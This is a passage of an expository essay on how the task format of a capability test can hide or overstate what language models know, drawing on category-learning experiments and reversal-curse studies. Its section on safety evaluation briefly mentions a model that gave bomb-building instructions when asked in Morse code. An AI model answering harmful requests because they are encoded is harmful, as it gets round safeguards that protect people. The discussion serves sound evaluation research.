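# Do capability tests in a single task format miss what AI models know?

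## What a test score in one task format can and cannot show

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can and cannot do. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text and can, as a result, answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Nobody can determine a model's abilities by reading its code, so people test it by asking it questions. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and usually report a single score, the share of questions the model answered correctly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers and regulators rely on such results when they decide whether a system is safe to deploy.

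Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, whereas users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it did on one set of problems. Psychologists, who have long had the same trouble with personality questionnaires, say a measurement has construct validity when it accurately reflects what the tester wants to measure. Benchmarks can lose construct validity because the questions leaked into the training text or because the answer key has errors. Even if the questions are new and the answer key is correct, a test in which every question describes a thing and asks for its category might not show everything a model knows.

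### Formats, capabilities and two kinds of error

A *task format* is the way a tester asks a question and collects the answer. A geography teacher can ask students whether Canberra is the capital of Australia (yes or no), ask which of four cities is the capital (multiple choice), or have them complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" (completion). She can also ask for a paragraph on how Australia is governed (free text). The fact is the same throughout, but a student's marks may differ between formats. Carro and colleagues use the term "task mode" for much the same thing, and separate closed-ended tasks, where the subject picks from a given set of answers, from open-ended ones, where it produces its own.

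Formats also differ in what is given and what must be supplied. In *classification*, the task is to name an item's category, or say whether it belongs to a given one, based on the item itself or its attributes. For example, a birdwatcher sees a red breast and says "robin". In *attribute prediction*, the task is to supply a missing attribute of an item, given its category and perhaps some of its other attributes. For example, someone who hears that the neighbours have bought a beagle expects floppy ears. Psychologists call this feature inference and have compared it with classification in experiments on how people learn categories. Outside the laboratory, people switch between ways of using a category without noticing. *LECAT* (2026), a study of category learning in language models, gives the example of a lime, which a shopper picks out by shape and colour and a diner recognises in a dessert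 by its sourness.

A *capability* is something a system can do when asked in at least one reasonable way, as distinct from its score on any one test. A pianist who plays a sonata from memory has that capability even if she could not write out the score. The definition depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. A question that contains its own answer plainly does not, but other cases are harder to judge.

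A test in a single format can produce two kinds of error. A *miss* is a result that counts knowledge as absent when another fair format shows it to be present. Hu and Frank (2024) point out in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that infants of six to nine months, who cannot yet talk, look at objects that someone names. They would score zero on a vocabulary test that required speech. An *overstatement* is a result that credits a model with knowledge it cannot use outside that format. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who copies the right answers but can do nothing else with the subject. In the corresponding formal terms of *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a test is sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes.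 An unsound test can produce overstatements, and an incomplete test can produce misses.

### Why a pass and a failure support different conclusions

If a model answers many new classification questions correctly, far more often than it would by guessing, there is little doubt that it can classify such items when asked in that format. How far the ability extends to other formats remains open. A failure leaves open even whether the model has the knowledge, because it may lack it or something in the format may keep the model from using it.

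Hu and Frank call such obstacles *task demands*, a term from developmental psychology for features of a task that make it harder in ways unrelated to the capacity being tested. In an arithmetic test, for example, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas replacing bare sums with word problems changes only the task demands. On their account, removing task demands therefore makes a test purer rather than more lenient.

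Cognitive scientists draw a more general distinction, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (what the subject does on a particular occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models, arguing that neither a single pass nor a single failure settles whether a model has a capacity. Its example is the false-belief test, in which a child has to say where a character will look for an object that someone moved without the character seeing. A child may fail because she does not understand the wording. Likewise, a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the required form but still assign the higher probability to the right continuation of the story.

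Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models apply the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely in one direction, distrusting good results and taking bad ones at face value. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of treating every failure as a lack of competence. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a distant subject. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave language models the same task with a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The first comparison had confused a difference in preparation with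 a difference in ability.

A model can also fail a test item because it has too little computation, just as a student may be unable to do a sum in her head but can do it easily with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf show one item from work by Geiping and colleagues on an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing any number of times before it answers. The model has to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds of processing it favours "jars", and after more rounds it favours the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is a single illustrative item, but the model's first answer to it was clearly not evidence that the model could not solve the problem.

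Blaming the test format is risky because it can excuse any failure. The dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it is to tell when the format is at fault. Webb and colleagues reported that models match or surpass average human performance on analogies such as "If ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet, told the models the new order, and saw performance drop. They concluded that the models lack any general ability to reason by analogy, which would mean the original scores overstated their ability. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool, so the new scores underestimated the models' ability. Both explanations fit both sets of results, but giving a model a tool that counts would help decide between them. If counting is the obstacle, the model's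 performance should recover, and if it doesn't, the format explanation has failed. A claim that the format is to blame should always come with a test like this.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which parts of a test are obstacles to showing an ability. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study that gives models false-belief tests, describes such a disagreement about toddlers. It cites Scott and Baillargeon for the view that children under two can pass once the test no longer depends on complex language, and Heyes for the view that only a test in language can show that a child understands false belief. The disagreement is over whether language is a task demand or part of what the test is for, so data from the two formats cannot settle it alone.

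### Three mushroom pickers

An invented example shows how much a classification test can miss. Two kinds of mushroom, A and B, are equally common in a wood. Red caps occur in 90% of A and 10% of B. A ring round the stem occurs in 95% of both, and within each kind it is independent of cap colour. Ruth has learned how cap colour relates to kind but knows nothing about rings. Omar knows how common both attributes are in each kind. Ines knows everything Omar knows, but can recall it only when given the name of the kind. She can describe kind A when she hears its name, but she cannot name the kind of a mushroom she is shown.

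The tester first shows them 200 mushrooms, 100 of kind A and 100 of kind B, and asks for the kind of each. The red caps belong to 90 As and 10 Bs, and the remaining caps to 10 As and 90 Bs. Ruth calls every red cap an A and the rest Bs, and scores 90%. Omar can also look at the ring, but 95 mushrooms of each kind have one, so it doesn't change the odds. He also scores 90%, which is the best anyone could do from these two attributes. Ines has to guess and scores 50%.

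Now the tester names the kind and asks whether a random mushroom of that kind has a ring. Ruth tosses a coin and is right half the time. Omar and Ines say yes and are right 95% of the time.

| | Shown a mushroom: which kind? | Told the kind: red cap? | Told the kind: ring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (cap colour only) | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Omar (both attributes) | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Ines (both, but only from the name) | 50% | 90% | 95% |

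A tester with only the first column would conclude that Ruth and Omar know the same things and that Ines knows nothing. That conclusion misses what Ines does know. Ruth's 90% accurately measures how well she sorts, but it overstates her knowledge if someone takes it to mean that she knows what these mushrooms are like. This is because classification rewards knowledge of the attributes that differ between the kinds and ignores the attributes they share, however important those are. If the shared attribute were "is poisonous" instead of "has a ring", Ruth would still sort as well as Omar but would have no idea whether to eat either kind.

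### Correcting for guesses

Ines's 50% is what a coin would get, and a coin does worse on a test with more options. To compare formats one therefore rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula above assumes that a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing right. Accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula. On a yes-or-no test, where c is 0.50, an accuracy of 80% becomes (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. On a test with four options, where c is 0.25, an accuracy of 70% also becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

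Schoolteachers have long made the same correction by deducting marks for wrong answers. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1 / (options − 1) for a wrong one. With four options, 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones score 70 − 30/3 = 60 out of 100, as before. The company Hugging Face adopted the correction for its public ranking of models, and explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that a raw score of 50 on a two-choice benchmark would count as 0.

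Papers differ on what counts as chance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the accuracy of uniform guessing among the answers on offer, which is a half for a binary judgement and a fifth for a question with five options. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a stricter standard, the accuracy of the best constant answer. Omar's 95% on the ring question becomes (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.90 under the first standard but 0 under the second, because answering "yes" every time is also right 95% of the time. Omar does know something that someone who always answers "yes" does not, but this question alone cannot show it. The tester would have to add questions about attributes that most of the mushrooms lack, for which "yes" would usually be wrong.

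The correction also does nothing about obstacles. It changes Ines's score from 50% to 0 without changing what she knows.

### What each error costs

In safety testing, underestimating a model's abilities and overestimating them are not equally harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes dangerous-capability evaluations as proxy tasks that should show whether a system is near a threshold at which it could enable severe harm. If a test underestimates those abilities, the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. An overestimate leads the developer to restrict a model that could not have done the harm, and users lose access to something useful.

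How far this should tilt the decision depends on how much more harmful a miss is than an overstatement. Let p be the probability, after testing, that the model has the dangerous capability. Restricting the model does less expected harm when p times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of an overstatement. If a miss is nine times as harmful, that happens once p passes 10%. The figure of nine is made up, and a real one would be hard to defend, but nine is probably too low for harms on the scale these tests address. A developer can also lift a restriction after further testing, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on other people's computers.

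A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation is a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may get more out of it with better prompts, and that developers should publish it as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) adds that decision-makers should keep conservative safety margins. This advice is sound where tests miss capabilities, but a score can also overstate what a model can do, and then it is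 not a lower bound.

Which error is worse also depends on whether the capability is dangerous. When people want to rely on a model, for medical advice for instance, overstating its ability hurts them, while understating it only delays a useful product. Kearns names premature medical deployment among the harms that follow from misjudged capabilities.

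## People who learn categories by sorting and by predicting attributes

The three mushroom pickers were invented, but psychologists have run similar experiments with real people. An experimenter makes up categories, teaches them to different groups in different ways, and gives every group the same test. Yamauchi and Markman (1998) reported two such experiments in *Category Learning by Inference and Classification*, and much of the later work on the subject responds to them.

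### Three ways to learn the same categories

Yamauchi and Markman taught the same categories to three groups. The classification group saw one item at a time, with all its attributes, and had to name its category. The attribute prediction group was told each item's category, saw all but one of its attributes, and had to supply the missing one. A mixed group classified on some trials and predicted attributes on others.

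Yamauchi and Markman (1996) had already used these three groups in a short report, *The use of exemplar information in classification-based and inference-based category learning*. Participants received feedback immediately after each answer and continued until they reached a set standard, if they ever did. For those predicting attributes, the missing attribute changed from trial to trial, so learning just one was not enough. The mixed group spent half its trials on each task. Afterwards, everyone did both tasks, on items from the training and on new ones. Psychologists call this last stage a transfer test because it shows whether learning carries over to questions the learner has not practised.

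Two made-up kinds of beetle, morks and tivs, illustrate how much the tasks differ. The typical mork has a round head, a long tail, thick legs and a spotted back, and the typical tiv has a square head, a short tail, thin legs and a plain back. Each of the four morks has one attribute typical of tivs (one has a square head, another a short tail, and so on), and each of the four tivs has one typical of morks. Such experiments often use categories built like this because, like natural categories, they have typical members and odd ones.

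Someone who sorts these beetles by head shape alone gets six of the eight right. To get all eight right, she must either weigh several attributes against each other or memorise individual beetles. Someone who predicts attributes is instead told, for example, that a beetle is a mork with a short tail, thick legs and a spotted back, and has to say what its head is like. He will be right if he knows that morks tend to have round heads, so he never has to compare morks with tivs.

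Yamauchi and Markman concluded that classification and attribute prediction, though closely related, call for different strategies, and that the strategy people need shapes how they learn categories. On their account, classification teaches people what separates one category from another, while attribute prediction teaches them what the members of one category have in common, which amounts to a *prototype*, a mental picture of the typical member.

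In one of the 1996 experiments, an attribute such as a round head looked the same every time it appeared. In the other, each attribute came in four different drawings, so no two items were identical. Among people who learned by classification, 7 of 24 failed to learn the categories in the time allowed with the fixed drawings, and 23 of 24 failed with the varied drawings. The variation made no difference to the attribute prediction and mixed groups, where more than 85% of participants learned the categories in both experiments. Yamauchi and Markman inferred that people who sort rely on remembering particular items, which stops working when no two items look the same, whereas people who predict attributes learn something more abstract.

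These numbers measure how many people learned, though, not what the successful learners knew. Sorting may have been the harder task, and varied pictures may lower performance more on a harder task. The best evidence against this explanation is the mixed group, which still coped even though half its trials were classification trials with the same varied drawings.

*Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020) reviews earlier work, including a result from Anderson, Ross and Chin-Parker (2002). People who had learned by predicting attributes were better at classifying an item from a single attribute than from the whole item, although the whole item contains more information. A possible reason is that they had no practice in classifying items whose attributes conflict. Someone who knows that morks have round heads can easily go from a round head to "mork", but every complete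 beetle has at least one attribute that suggests the wrong category. A tester who showed this learner only whole beetles would underestimate what he knew about morks, even though the learner has to name a category in both tasks.

Most experiments on categories before these had taught people by classification alone. *Effects of Category-Learning on Categorization An Analysis of Inference-Based and Classification-Based Learning*, an earlier comparison of the same three methods, criticizes this practice for assuming that what people use a category for doesn't affect how they learn it. Markman and Ross made a broader objection in a 2003 review, *Category use and category learning*. They argued that laboratories had relied so heavily on classification that the resulting theories were too narrow to explain natural categories, which people form while using them for many other things, such as making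 predictions, solving problems and talking to each other.

### Which attributes the questions ask about

The beetle example also shows a weakness in the claim that predicting attributes teaches people what is typical. There are sixteen possible questions about the morks, one for each attribute of each beetle. The right answer is the typical attribute in twelve and the exception in four. If the experimenter asks only the twelve, a participant who always answers "round, long, thick, spotted" gets full marks and has no reason to notice any exceptions. If the experimenter asks all sixteen, the same answers score 75%, and to do better the participant has to learn which morks have exceptions and what those exceptions are.

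In *More than one kind of inference*, Sweller and Hayes (2010) ran three experiments comparing people who learned categories by classifying items with two groups who learned by predicting attributes. One prediction group had to supply only typical attributes, and the other had to supply both typical and atypical ones. The first group concentrated on typical attributes, as expected from Yamauchi and Markman's account. The second group and the people who learned by classification learned both kinds. Their knowledge of the atypical attributes affected their later predictions about familiar items in the first two experiments and about new items in the third.

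So part of the apparent effect of task format came from which attributes the questions covered. This narrows Yamauchi and Markman's account but doesn't overturn its main idea, that people learn what their task makes them attend to. Moving from sorting to prediction usually changes the content of the questions as well as their form, so a difference in scores could come from either.

### Labels, rules and questions that run both ways

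The two tasks also differ because a person who predicts an attribute can see the category's name, while a person who classifies has to supply it. Morgan and Johansen suspected that seeing the name encourages people to build rules around it, such as "thabs have wide wings". They tested this with eight pictures of rocket ships, each with three attributes that could take two values, and divided the ships equally between two categories. In their second and larger experiment, 416 students learned to sort the ships or to predict one of their attributes, over 320 trials. The categories depended on a single attribute for some students and on two or three for others.

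When one attribute was enough to determine the category, students who predicted that attribute were more accurate early in training than those who sorted. Morgan and Johansen's explanation is that a sorter starts with three attributes, any of which might matter, whereas a predictor starts with a name and tries linking it to the attribute in question. This habit could also cause errors. In the first experiment, which had 15 students in each condition, one set of categories followed a simple rule for six of the eight ships and broke it for the other two. About half of the predictors stuck with the simple rule for long stretches and kept getting the same two ships wrong. Significantly fewer sorters did so, although an equally simple rule was available to them. In the second experiment, where the attributes were easier to put into words, far fewer people stuck with the simple rule, so how strongly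 people rely on the label seems to depend a good deal on the materials.

Both groups still relied mostly on rules. In the second experiment, 64% of the students who learned their categories could state an accurate rule afterwards. Accuracy often jumped from chance to near perfect within a few rounds, as one would expect when someone suddenly discovers a rule. Morgan and Johansen take this as evidence against the view that sorting and predicting produce different kinds of knowledge. A student can use a rule such as "thabs have wide wings" either to name a ship or to describe one.

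In the transfer test at the end, every student answered both sorting and attribute-prediction questions, without feedback. Among those who had learned the task they trained on, the largest drop in accuracy on the other task was 0.13, or about one extra mistake in eight questions. Such a small drop is evidence against the view that the two formats reveal quite separate stores of knowledge.

The choice of questions explains at least some of it. All the prediction questions in training were about one attribute, which Morgan and Johansen chose because it could always be worked out from the category and the other two attributes. Suppose that attribute is wing width. If the category and the other attributes leave only one possible width, then changing only the wings must move the ship into the other category. Wing width therefore always mattered for sorting, and anyone who had learned to sort the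 ships must have attended to it. The prediction questions in the transfer comparison were about the same attribute, so none of them concerned an attribute that both kinds share, like the ring on the mushroom's stem.

The small drop is good evidence that people can reverse a short rule. It is weaker evidence about categories that no short rule captures, and Morgan and Johansen point out that few researchers think people represent real-world categories by rules alone. *Cognition of relational discovery* (2023) describes an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues with more abstract material, in which the training task made a larger difference. People who learned by filling in missing parts of an item were better at discovering how its parts related to each other, and better on *far transfer*, which means applying what they learned to very different material. They did worse during training and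 on *near transfer*, where the new items resemble the old ones. A tester who looked only at training scores, or only at near transfer, would have wrongly predicted which group would do better on far transfer.

### Two ways of asking for a category

Even two versions of classification can teach different things. In *The effect of training methodology on knowledge representation in categorization*, Hélie, Shamloo and Ell (2017) showed people discs filled with parallel stripes that varied in width and tilt. In the first experiment, tilt alone determined the category. The stripes averaged about 17 degrees from horizontal in category A, 38 in B, 59 in C and 80 in D. Thirty people answered "A or B?" and "C or D?", while another 31 answered questions like "Is this an A?" Both groups saw the same discs. For the second group, discs outside the category in question came from the same neighbouring category,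 so a disc that was not an A was always a B.

Average accuracy rose from 58.5% in the first hundred trials to 76.6% in the fifth hundred, with no significant difference between the two groups. The experimenters then asked everyone to tell B from C, a comparison that had not come up in training. The "A or B?" group scored 56.3%, close to guessing, while the "Is this an A?" group scored 70.9%. Corrected for chance, accuracy fell from about 0.53 in both groups at the end of training to 0.13 in the "A or B?" group and 0.42 in the "Is this an A?" group.

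The numbers make sense if many people in the "A or B?" group had learned only where one category ends and the next begins. A line at about 28 degrees separates A from B, and another at about 70 degrees separates C from D. Most discs in B and C fall between those two lines, so people can tell them apart if they know roughly what each category looks like, but not if they know only the lines.

Hélie and colleagues also fitted two mathematical models to each person's answers to infer which kind of knowledge they had. One model was based on dividing lines and the other on the spread of each category. The spread model fitted better for 21 of the 31 people in the "Is this an A?" group and 12 of the 30 in the other group. This is weaker evidence than the gap between 56.3% and 70.9%, which does not depend on the modelling. They chose between the models by how well each predicted a person's answers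 on the final test, where the dividing-line model predicts guessing, so people who failed the test were likely to count as having learned dividing lines. Some of them may have learned hardly anything. In the "Is this an A?" group, the ten people assigned to the dividing-line model had reached only 55.1% by the end of training, which is not reliably better than chance.

In a second experiment, with 59 people, the discs looked the same, but the categories now depended on stripe width and tilt together, in a way that no simple verbal rule describes. This time the form of the question made no significant difference. Accuracy averaged 74.0% at the end of training and 69.2% on the new comparison. The wording of a classification question can therefore change what people learn, but it did so only when they could sort by an easy rule. *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training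 Task* (2016) cites other evidence that people learn and generalise such easily stated distinctions differently from those that combine several dimensions.

### Learning tasks and measuring tasks

These experiments mainly vary the task people *learn* from, whereas changing the format of a capability test changes only how a finished model's knowledge is *measured*. The experiments therefore don't show whether a language model tested only by classification also has knowledge of attributes.

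The full design is a table with a row for each learning task and a column for each measuring task. Yamauchi and Markman mainly ask how the rows differ. Someone testing a finished model has only one row, the training the model received, and can compare only the columns. If people who learned by sorting do badly on attribute questions, they may never have learned the attributes, in which case their low score accurately reflects what they know.

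Lancaster, Shelhamer and Homa (2012) is closer to the situation of someone testing an AI model, because everyone in its two experiments learned by classification and the test questions then varied. Participants saw items with one, two or three attributes missing and had to choose either the category label or an attribute. Their choices depended on how strongly the attributes were associated with the category and with each other. People who had only practised sorting had therefore learned something about which attributes occur together, which could not have been seen directly in a test that asked only for labels on complete items.

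Language models also learn differently from all of these groups. A model that completes the sentence "A robin has a red..." is predicting an attribute, but its training text usually includes some sentences that mention the bird first and others that mention the breast first. This most resembles the mixed group's training, though only loosely, because nobody controlled the mixture. There is no good reason to expect a model to favour prototypes, or to build rules around labels, just because some students did so after a few hundred trials with rocket ships. We also can't use the sizes of the human effects to predict how large a gap between two formats will be in a model.

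The comparison with people is closer when developers train a model further on a single task, such as sorting messages into harmful and harmless. The model may learn only what separates the two groups in its training examples, much as the "A or B?" group learned the boundary between A and B. Worked examples in a prompt may also mix training with testing. A tester who puts ten solved classification problems before the real question is also giving the model a short lesson in one format.

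In any test, equal scores on one task do not establish equal knowledge. Ruth and Omar illustrate this, and the first experiment by Hélie and colleagues showed it in two groups of real learners. Sweller and Hayes's result also gives a rule for designing comparisons. A tester who wants to know whether format matters needs *matched items*, which are questions about the same content in two or more formats. Without them, a gap in scores may reflect only which attributes each version asked about.

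Matched items can show that a model answers one form of a question but fails another. To find out whether the failure comes from how the model learned the fact, researchers also need to know what its training text contained and in what form. They rarely know this for commercial models, but they can control it by training a model themselves on made-up facts.

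## Models trained on invented biographies: facts that some questions reach and others do not

If a language model correctly answers that Joe Biden was born in an even year, it may have recalled 1942 and worked out that it is even, or its training data may have stated that he was born in an even year. If it answers incorrectly, it may never have learned his birth year. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what was in the training data.

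Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch only on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They therefore knew which facts each model had read, in what words and in what order.

### Questions about half the people

Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the first five independently at random, so a model can't guess someone's university from her birthplace. The employer determines the sixth. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her biography has six short sentences, one for each attribute, and her name always comes first.

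Researchers first train the model on everyone's biography. They then train it further on a narrower task, a step called *fine-tuning*, using questions and answers about half the people. Finally, they test it on the same kinds of question about the other half. Its training included these people's biographies but no questions about them, so it cannot have memorised the answers. Fine-tuning also gave it plenty of practice with the question format, so an unfamiliar format can't explain a failure.

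The simplest task is retrieval, in which the model must state an attribute of a named person, such as Anya's birth city. Models trained on five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences in varying order, answered 96.6% of these questions correctly on average, compared with 9.7% for models trained on only one biography of each person. Yet the models trained on single biographies had memorised the text and could reproduce it. Testing them by having them continue a biography would have revealed facts that direct questions missed.

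In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) looked for the reason using *probes*, simple programs trained to read a fact off a model's internal activity as it processes each word. In models trained on varied biographies of each person, the activity at a person's name contained nearly all of that person's attributes. In models trained on a single biography per person, the information was spread over the other words of the biography as well. A question includes the name but not those other words, so the model lacks the cues it learned to rely on.

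Neither a larger model nor more fine-tuning fixed this. Mixing questions about half the people into the training from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that giving some people varied biographies made the model better at answering questions about people who had only one. Whether a model can use a fact about one person therefore depends partly on how its training data described other people.

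The order of facts within an answer also matters. Some of the models were trained on biographies that always mentioned a person's employer before the employer's city. These models did almost perfectly when asked for the company and then the city, but much worse when asked for the city first. Similarly, a model could correctly give a full birth date such as October 2, 1996 but fail when asked only for the year, because it had learned to produce the year after the month and day, as in the biographies. A test that asked only for the year would not show that the model could give it as part of the full date.

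### Using a fact without writing it down

Allen-Zhu and Li then asked questions that required one more step. In the first type, which they call classification, the model has to sort a named person by a stored attribute, such as whether she was born in an even month. In comparison, it has to identify which of two people has the later birth month. They also gave each of the 100 fields of study an arbitrary "luckiness" number from 0 to 99, with communications at 28 and music at 99, and asked similar questions about those numbers.

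The starting models could retrieve birth dates almost perfectly and subjects of study 98% of the time. Some were then fine-tuned to answer the new questions immediately, and others to write the relevant attribute first, such as "October" before "Yes". Writing the attribute first is a very short *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. The table gives results after fine-tuning on 50,000 people, and "guessing" means always giving the most common answer.

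| Task | Guessing | Immediate answer | Immediate answer, chance-corrected | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 0.91 | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 0.69 | 99.0% |
| Luckiness of subject, remainder after dividing by 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 0.15 | 99.3% |
| Whose subject is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.00 | 98.4% |

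The questions about months show that a model can learn to skip the written step, though very slowly. After training on 10,000 people, the model still got only 75.9% of the questions right, even though there are only twelve months to sort into odd and even. With the subjects, skipping the step hardly worked at all. The bottom rows of immediate answers, read alone, could suggest that the model didn't know what anyone studied, but it scored 98% on retrieval. That score, read alone, could lead someone to overestimate how well the model could compare two people's subjects.

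The difficulty seems to come from the extra step. A model trained to give the luckiness number itself, which only requires learning a new name for each subject, answered 91.7% correctly without writing the subject first. A model trained to give the remainder after dividing that number by 5 answered 31.6% correctly, even though it had only five possible answers instead of a hundred.

Writing the attribute down helps because it splits the question into two steps the model can already do. Going from "Anya" to "October" is ordinary retrieval. After writing "October", the model only has to judge whether October is an even month, which requires no knowledge of Anya. The remaining errors mostly come from retrieval. In one run, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it guessed on the other 9% and got half right, it would score 95.5%, close to its actual score of 94.2%.

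Training models to write out the attribute before answering did little to improve their accuracy when they had to answer immediately. On questions about which person's subject was luckier, models that had seen the written step in half their training examples scored 55.0% when answering without it, compared with 53.9% for models that had never seen the step. Extra training on plain retrieval also made little difference.

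Allen-Zhu and Li overstate these limits. They write that models ranking the 100 subjects barely beat guessing even after 2.5 million training examples, but in their own results a larger model reached about 70%, against 50.5% for guessing. Only accuracy at giving the exact difference stayed near 1%. For ranking, at least, the evidence shows that models learn very inefficiently, not that they cannot learn.

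### From the attributes back to the name

In *inverse search*, the model is given some attributes and has to name the person who has them. Even when Allen-Zhu and Li supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name, accuracy was close to zero. Varied biographies didn't help, and neither did a larger model or mixing the questions into the original training.

The likely cause is that these models learn by predicting the next word. If every biography of Anya Briar Forger begins with her name, the model gets practice at predicting her birthday from her name, but never the reverse. When Allen-Zhu and Li moved the names to the end of the biographies, accuracy on the same questions improved, but the model was then recalling the facts in the order it had read them.

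Writing down an intermediate step first solved the problem for birth months because the model could retrieve the missing attribute from the name. This doesn't work the same way in inverse search, where the question gives the attributes and the model has to find the name.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently reported the same failure and gave it the name that is still used. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a much larger model made by OpenAI, on facts about fictitious celebrities. Some facts put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For these celebrities, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. For celebrities introduced by name first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and the right name from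 the description 0.0% of the time.

Berglund and colleagues also found that the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Adding training examples about other celebrities, with their facts in both orders, didn't help. The model could reverse a statement in its prompt, so it had no general difficulty with the logic. The researchers tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" changes what the model stores about A, because that helps it predict B, but does not change what it stores about B.

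In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six models on similar invented celebrities, then asked the same reversed questions in two formats. For people introduced by name first, the models produced the name from the description only 0.3% to 3.9% of the time, but chose it correctly from four options 65% to 78% of the time. One model scored 2.2% when producing the name and 70.3% when choosing it, or 0.60 after correcting for chance.

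The options probably let the models answer without reversing the fact. A model that sees "Uriah Hawthorne" among the options can recall what it read after that name and check whether it fits. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name. For people introduced by description first, multiple choice missed knowledge that an open question found. The models produced the right name from the description between 85% and 94% of the time, but did little or no better than guessing when they had to choose it from four options. This fits the same explanation, because a model that starts from the names in the options would have to recall descriptions it read before those names, which the models seem unable to do.

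Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the words in reverse order, keeping names and similar phrases intact. The reversed text trains the model to predict a name from the words that originally followed it, which ordinary text does not. For the same amount of computation, these models did far better than ordinary ones on reversal tasks.

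Training that helps models answer reversed questions seems to add a second fact rather than join the two directions into one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods in which models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. These methods helped only if the hidden words included the name or other item that a reversed question asks for. Inside the models, the researchers found little sign of a single record usable from either end, and their measurements fit two separate entries better. If so, a correct answer in one direction is little evidence about the other unless the tester knows that the model has read the fact both ways.

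### How a person differs from a category

The word "classification" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. When Allen-Zhu and Li's model classifies Anya's birth month as even, it starts from a known individual and sorts her by a stored attribute. A birdwatcher who sees a red breast and says "robin" starts from the attributes and arrives at a name. Inverse search is much closer to the birdwatcher's task, and retrieval is closer to attribute prediction. The biography models resemble Ines, the mushroom picker who could use what she knew only when given the name.

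But a person is only a partial stand-in for a category. Anya has one birthday, whereas robins vary, and a birdwatcher must be able to recognise robins she has never seen. The attributes of a category also tend to occur together, as feathers and beaks do, while Anya's were drawn separately, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Inverse search also requires picking one name out of 100,000, whereas most sorting tasks offer only a few categories.

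Reversing a statement about a category can also change its meaning. "Anya was born in Princeton on that date" can be reversed if she is the only person who was, but "a dog is a mammal" can't, because many mammals are not dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. A fair reversed question would ask which animals are mammals and accept "dogs" as an answer. Real text also mentions categories in both orders, so a model will rarely have read about dogs in one direction only. The near-zero scores on inverse search are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail at ordinary classification.

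### GPT-4, Llama 3 and later models

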